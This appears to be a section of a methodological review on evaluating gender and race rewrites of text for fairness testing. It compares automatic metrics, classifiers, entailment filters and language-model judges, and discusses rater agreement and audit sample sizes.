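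Simple edits can leave contradictions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a phrase about race and sex to the start of medical exam questions and found that 20.3% of answers changed. In one edited question, a phrase introducing a 45-year-old white man comes directly before the original opening about a 25-year-old woman, so the patient seems to have two ages and two sexes. They call their method a stress test, not a clean measure of the effect of race or sex.

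It isn't clear how much such contradictions matter in general. DeepSeek changed slightly fewer ratings for a man called Keisha than for a man called DeShawn, so a mismatched name doesn't necessarily make a model less stable. The mismatch did weaken the apparent bias, from a ratio of 2.15 to 1.57. A word swap that doesn't change names could therefore underestimate bias.

A language model can remove contradictions, but the instruction has to specify whose gender to change. *Sense and Sensitivity* prompts the model to swap all male and female terms, including *mother* and *father*. A model that followed this literally would change "her mother had breast cancer" to "his father had breast cancer". Breast cancer is much rarer in men, and a case in the father could point to an inherited mutation, so the swap would change the medical facts as well as the patient's gender.

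## Comparing the checks on one set of rewrites

No single score covers all six requirements, and the gaps are easiest to see in a short example. The original sentence is "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule", and the instruction is to change the woman to a man. The reference rewrite is "unfortunately for him, I recently changed his schedule". The table shows the outputs of four hypothetical systems.

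| Output | Word error rate | BLEU | Necessary changes made | Changes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unfortunately for him, I recently changed his schedule" | 0% | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| "unfortunately for him, I recently changed him schedule" | 12.5% | 70.7 | 50% | 50% |
| "unfortunately for her, I recently changed her schedule" | 25% | 0 | 0% | None made |
| "unfortunately for him, I recently lost his schedule" | 12.5% | 59.5 | 100% | 67% |

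Word error rate is the edit distance in words divided by the length of the reference. The rewrite with "him schedule" has one wrong word in eight, or 12.5%. The unchanged copy has two, or 25%.

The output with "lost" is fluent and refers to the man as male throughout, but it describes a different event. Its word error rate is also 12.5%, so the metric penalizes this change in meaning no more than a grammatical error.

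### Why an unchanged copy looks better than it is

The copy's error rate is only 25%, even though it contains neither of the two necessary changes, because the other six words did not need to change. In a 40-word passage with the same two pronouns, the copy's error rate would be 5%.

An error rate therefore means little without the copy's error rate for comparison. A simple correction is to calculate the share of the copy's errors that a system removed. The trained model in *They, Them, Theirs* removed 92%, lowering the error rate from 12.40% to 0.99%, while the best German model of Amrhein and colleagues removed 36%.

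Counting whole sentences doesn't solve the problem. In the balanced test set that Alhafni and colleagues built for the Arabic competition, 38.5% of the sentences mark neither the speaker's gender nor the listener's, and many of the others already match the requested combination of genders. Based on their counts, a program that changed nothing would get about 68% of the requested rewrites exactly right.

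The error rate also depends on whether mistakes are counted per sentence or per word. *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP* (2021) reports that, on one set of sentences that needed no change, a rewriter wrongly converted 5.3 words per 100 sentences, or 1.13 per 100 words.

Scoring only the words that must change gives the copy 0% and "him schedule" 50%, which distinguishes both from the correct rewrite. But "lost his schedule" gets full marks because both pronouns are right. The last column shows that error, since only two of the system's three changes are in the reference. A rewriter needs to score well on both columns, which are the recall and precision of the MaxMatch scorer used for Arabic.

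### What the other automatic scores measure

BLEU is based on the share of an output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the reference. If these four shares are p₁ to p₄, then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output, so outputs that are too short lose points. For "him schedule", the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5. Their product is exactly 1/4, and its fourth root is 0.707.

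"Lost his schedule" also has one wrong word, but it scores lower, at 59.5, because of where the error is rather than how bad it is. The wrong word is further from the end of the sentence, so more runs of three or four words contain it.

The copy scores 0 because its two wrong words leave no run of four intact. This happens only in short texts. If a 40-word passage had two wrong words, well apart and away from both ends, BLEU would be 87. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, and copies then do well. In *They, Them, Theirs* an unchanged copy scores 90.32, and the two real systems score 99.63 and 99.44. (ROUGE-2 also counts shared pairs of words, and a copy benefits in the same way.)

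BLEU mainly measures how closely a rewrite's wording matches the reference. It barely drops when the rewrite misses a pronoun in a long passage, and it penalises a good rewrite that uses different words from the reference.

The score also depends on which text an output is compared with. Fryer and colleagues had no reference rewrites, so they compared each output with the original. The correct rewrite of the schedule sentence would get a plain BLEU of 0 against its original, so a filter based on this comparison can also discard good rewrites of short texts.

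BERTScore replaces exact matches with similar meanings. A language model turns each word of both texts into a vector that depends on the context. The score then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. If the xᵢ are the n vectors of the reference and the yⱼ are those of the output, all scaled to length 1, recall is

$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \, x_i \cdot y_j$$

Precision does the same starting from the output's words, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. BERTScore is meant to test whether a rewrite keeps the meaning, but *him* and *her* are similar words that occur in similar places. If their similarity were 0.9 and the other words matched perfectly, the copy would score (6 + 2 × 0.9)/8, or 0.975.

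Perplexity needs neither a reference nor the original. It measures how hard a language model finds it to predict a text of T words:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gives each of the eight words a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. If "him" before "schedule" gets only 1/5,000, the perplexity rises to 89. Perplexity measures fluency, so it should flag "him schedule", but it does not flag the unchanged copy or the rewrite that loses the schedule, because both are ordinary English.

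Perplexity isn't fully reliable even for grammar. The rules in *They, Them, Theirs* replace the ambiguous pronoun *her* with either *their* or *them*, whichever gives the sentence lower perplexity, and this is sometimes the wrong word. This is one reason the rules make more mistakes on sentences about women.

### Entailment in both directions

A stricter test of meaning asks whether each text follows from the other. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, argue that similarity between vectors is a poor substitute, because it accepts words that are merely on the same topic. They use a model trained on textual entailment and multiply its two probabilities:

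$$S(v, v') = P(v \text{ entails } v') \times P(v' \text{ entails } v)$$

They accept a pair if S is above a chosen threshold. Both directions are necessary. "I changed his schedule" follows from "I recently changed his schedule", but not the other way round, so a one-way test would accept a rewrite that drops the word *recently*.

A sentence about a woman doesn't entail the same sentence about a man, so Li and colleagues hide the words that express the attribute before checking entailment. All the outputs in the example then begin "unfortunately for (blank), I recently". The filter should reject "lost (blank) schedule", because losing a schedule is different from changing it.

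The filter can't check these words once they are hidden. "Him schedule" and the unchanged copy both pass because they match the original when the words are hidden in all three. A rewrite that turned a man's son into a daughter would also pass if the list of hidden words included *son* and *daughter*.

A rewrite shares nearly all its words with the original, and a weak entailment model may accept it for that reason alone. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that finds superficial patterns in training data and tests whether a classifier relies on them. Two common entailment models, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on shared words. When edits removed a large overlap between two texts but kept their logical relation, the probability of "entails" fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. On HANS, a test designed to catch this shortcut, BERT got about 52% right and RoBERTa got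 74%, where guessing gives 50%.

The next table shows what each check should do with the three bad outputs, judging by how the checks work.

| Check | "Him schedule" | Unchanged copy | "Lost his schedule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore against the original | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Perplexity | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attribute classifier | Probably passes | Fails | Passes |
| Two-way entailment, attribute words hidden | Passes | Passes | Fails |

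The last three checks together catch all three errors, and none of them does so alone.

### Classifiers that share the stereotype

An attribute classifier predicts which group a text is about, and the transfer score is the share of outputs it assigns to the target group. The score is a loose test of attribute transfer, because one *him* may be enough for the classifier to assign a passage to the target group even if the rewriter missed a later pronoun.

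A bigger problem is that the classifier learns from the same kind of text that the rewrites are meant to correct. Suppose it scores the evidence that a text is about a man by adding +2 for *he*, +1 for *surgeon* and −3 for *nurse*. "He is a surgeon" scores 3, which a standard logistic classifier converts to a 95% probability. "He is a nurse" scores −1, or 27%, so the classifier labels it as being about a woman.

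A program that discards failed transfers would keep the sentence about the male surgeon and throw out the one about the male nurse, which is the example that augmentation needs. A rewriter that changed *nurse* to *surgeon* along with the pronoun would get a better transfer score than one that followed the instruction. Tokpo and Calders used such a filter in their 2023 system, and nobody seems to have measured how many counter-stereotypical rewrites it removed.

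Classifiers used to check the label have the same fault. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two toxicity classifiers trained on internet comments. In both, removing words for religions lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by about 43 percentage points, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 48 to 49, and removing insults like *idiot* lowered it by 66 to 67. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of each pattern. Still, a program that used such a classifier to confirm that a rewrite is as toxic as its original would tend to reject the pairs that reveal the classifier's bias.

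A perplexity check can also favour stereotyped text. On CrowS-Pairs, every model that Qian and colleagues tested rated the more stereotyped sentence as more likely in over half of the pairs. A strict limit on perplexity could therefore remove more rewrites about male nurses than about female nurses.

Anyone planning to use a classifier can test for this first by writing a few hundred sentences that pair each attribute with each occupation, including unusual combinations, and comparing the error rates. Hiding the occupations during training might also help, though the classifier could pick up other cues.

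### Language models as judges

A large language model can answer questions otherwise left to people, such as whether the label is still right. It doesn't need a reference rewrite, and it may distinguish a lost schedule from a changed one. So far, the evidence on whether its answers are reliable comes mostly from related tasks.

The most relevant audit is part of *UNMASK*. GPT-4o edited texts to remove superficial patterns, such as negation words or the names of ethnic groups, while keeping the label. Qwen3-32B then judged whether the label still applied. The two models come from different companies, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own writing. If Qwen3-32B rejected an edit, GPT-4o received the reasons and tried again.

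One graduate-level reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label, 45 of 50 for textual entailment and 49 of 50 for internet comments. The other five entailment edits were borderline, such as *never* softened to *rarely*, but Ravuru and Srivastava counted them all as failures. About 30 of the 50 comment edits targeted identity words, so they are the closest match to demographic rewriting, but they removed a reference instead of turning one group into another.

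Qwen did worse on ambiguous texts. Ravuru and Srivastava tested it on 1,350 entailment items from ChaosNLI, a dataset of items on which people disagree, and it agreed with the majority 80.3% of the time. Five other models scored between 66.7% and 81.6%.

The test pairs each item with all three possible labels, only one of which is correct, so a judge that rejected every label would score 66.7%. The weakest model, Llama-3.3-70B, got the same score. Acceptance rates are more useful than overall scores. Qwen accepted 72.7% of the correct labels and 15.9% of the wrong ones.

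With these two rates, the quality of accepted rewrites depends heavily on the rewriter. If 90% of a rewriter's outputs keep their label, about 98% of the ones Qwen accepts will too. If only 60% do, the figure is 87%. Repeated attempts make errors more likely to get through. Qwen has a 15.9% chance of accepting each wrong version of a text, so if a rewriter produces four wrong versions, the chance that at least one is accepted is 50%, assuming the judgments are independent.

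The audit covered only accepted rewrites, so it doesn't show how many good ones the judge rejected. On the ambiguous items, the judge rejected more than a quarter of the good rewrites. If a judge rejected more good rewrites about one group than another, its filtering would unbalance the data.

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for edits meant to *change* a label, for example from a positive review to a negative one. The study compared 15 judge models with 90 people. Even the best type of judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of edits rated successful.

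The best judges came from a different model family than the editor and had no extra training on the dataset. High accuracy at labelling ordinary examples is a poor reason to choose a judge, because judges with that extra training were usually the most accurate on those examples but often agreed least with people about edited ones.

There are reasons to treat the 22.78 figure with care. It compares overall rates, so it doesn't show how often a judge and a person disagreed about the same edit. People also agreed only moderately with one another, yet the study reports, surprisingly, that they considered 100% of the entailment edits successful for every editor. Most of the judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and two are versions of the much older BERT and RoBERTa. Judging whether a label changed may also be harder than confirming that it stayed the same, because many edits leave a text halfway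 between two labels.

### How much agreement to expect

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of another task, suggests validating a judge by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. It tested a model that decides whether a chatbot's answer breaks a given rule. The model agreed with people in 86.7% of comparisons, and people agreed with each other in 88.9%. Because these rates are close, most of the model's disagreement with people seems to come from the difficulty of the task rather than a weakness of the model.

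Both percentages include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters gave their usual mix of answers at random. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. The correction matters most when one answer is very common. If two raters each say "label kept" for 95% of rewrites, they'll agree on 90.5% by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

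*Edit Recommendation* (2026) had a model vote three times on whether two editing requests would lead to the same edit. A person who couldn't see the votes checked 100 cases, half of which the model had judged to be matches, and agreed with the model on 93. The person agreed with 95% of the unanimous votes but only two of the four split votes, though four cases are too few to conclude much from. Having a person check split votes is still worthwhile because it takes little work.

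Judges can also be too generous about meaning. *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026* (Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, 2026) describes an entry in a competition where a language model scored the outputs and experts made spot checks. One task was to answer sexist statements. The system scored about 85% for politeness and for coherence with the input, but 65% for quality and relevance. The two researchers read all 47 outputs and assigned each one to a type of failure, most often an unnecessarily large change. The answer to "Girls are bad at science" was "People of all gender identities can excel in STEM fields", which is fluent and kind but replaces girls with people of all genders and science with STEM. Some change was necessary, since a reply has to contradict the statement, but the average score of 78% gives little sign of these problems.

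The same team's gender-neutral rewrites scored exactly 80% on each of three questions: removing assumptions about gender, using neutral terms, and quality. This could be a coincidence, or the judge may have formed one overall impression and repeated it, in which case the three questions provide no more information than one.

### An order for the checks

Cheap checks should come first, so that people spend their time on rewrites that have a chance of being right. A reasonable order is:

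1. Run automatic filters for different errors. For a gender swap, these could be a search for old pronouns, a limit on how much perplexity rises above the original's, and two-way entailment.
2. Have at least two people rate a random sample, with separate questions for attribute transfer, other people in the text, meaning and fluency.
3. Have other people label the originals and the rewrites afresh.
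4. Report the results for each attribute and each kind of text.
5. Give an unchanged copy the same scores as every other system.

To check the filters, someone should read a sample of the rewrites they reject, because reading only the accepted ones would not reveal that a filter is discarding good rewrites about male nurses.

The raters shouldn't know which system wrote each rewrite. Making the capitals and spacing uniform first keeps them from guessing, which they often could have done in the LaMDA test. Mixing in some unchanged copies and some rewrites by people also helps. A rater who passes the copies isn't reading carefully, and the scores for the human rewrites show how well a good system could do. Raters need separate questions because one overall score can't distinguish a grammatical error like "him schedule" from the rewrite that lost the schedule.

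When raters disagree, the rule for combining their answers can greatly change the result. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of refining scientific hypotheses, counts an error only if both raters flag it. The PANDA audit counts an error if either expert flags it, which more than doubles its rate of incomplete or incorrect rewrites. A study can report both figures without extra work.

No annotator giving fresh labels should see both versions of a text or its old label, since people tend to confirm an existing answer. The originals need fresh labels too, because some of the old ones may have been wrong. Relabeling would catch an entailment pair like the one with the aunt and the uncle, even if it had passed every earlier check.

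Averages can hide large differences between texts. In *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP*, the most common error on sentences that needed a change was leaving them unchanged, while the most common error on sentences that needed no change was altering pronouns and adjectives. A test set with only one of these sentence types would reveal only one of these errors. In *GATE X-E*, GPT-3.5 made the most errors on sentences translated from Finnish, mainly because they were longer and left more room for unrelated edits.

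If the rewrites are for a fairness test, the tester also needs paraphrases as a control, as in the medical studies.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose someone checks n randomly chosen rewrites and finds no errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest plausible error rate, roughly 3/n. The true rate could be as high as 11% after 25 clean rewrites, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300.

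When a check finds some errors, the range of plausible true rates is wider than most people expect. *Edit Recommendation* reports a range of 86% to 97% for its 93 out of 100, though most audits of this size print only the percentage. The same method gives about 88% to 97% for the 94 out of 100 in *UNMASK*, and 79% to 96% for the 45 out of 50 for entailment. The difference between 45 and 49 is weak evidence that the true rates differ, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five if they were equal.

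These ranges account only for chance in which sentences were sampled. They assume that the reviewer is always right, which can't be checked with only one reviewer. They also assume that errors occur independently. If a word list lacks *herself*, every sentence with that word is wrong for the same reason, and 100 sentences from three biographies give less information than 100 sentences from 100 biographies. Once the errors found in a sample are fixed, that sample no longer represents the data, so quoting an error rate requires a new one.

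The sample size needed depends on what the rewrites are for. For training data, an error rate of 5% may be tolerable, and finding no errors in about 60 rewrites would support a rate no higher than that. In a fairness test where the gap between groups is two percentage points, label errors of 2% could produce the whole gap. Ruling out that error rate takes a sample of about 150 rewrites with no errors, or a larger sample if even one has an error.

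Reporting separate results for each attribute requires checking even more rewrites. Each racial group is the target of only about one PANDA rewrite in 40, so a random sample of 300 would contain seven or eight for each group. It's better to draw the same number from every group and then weight the results to get an overall rate. Showing that a rewriter is equally good for two groups requires the most checking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, someone would have to check about 430 rewrites for each group.
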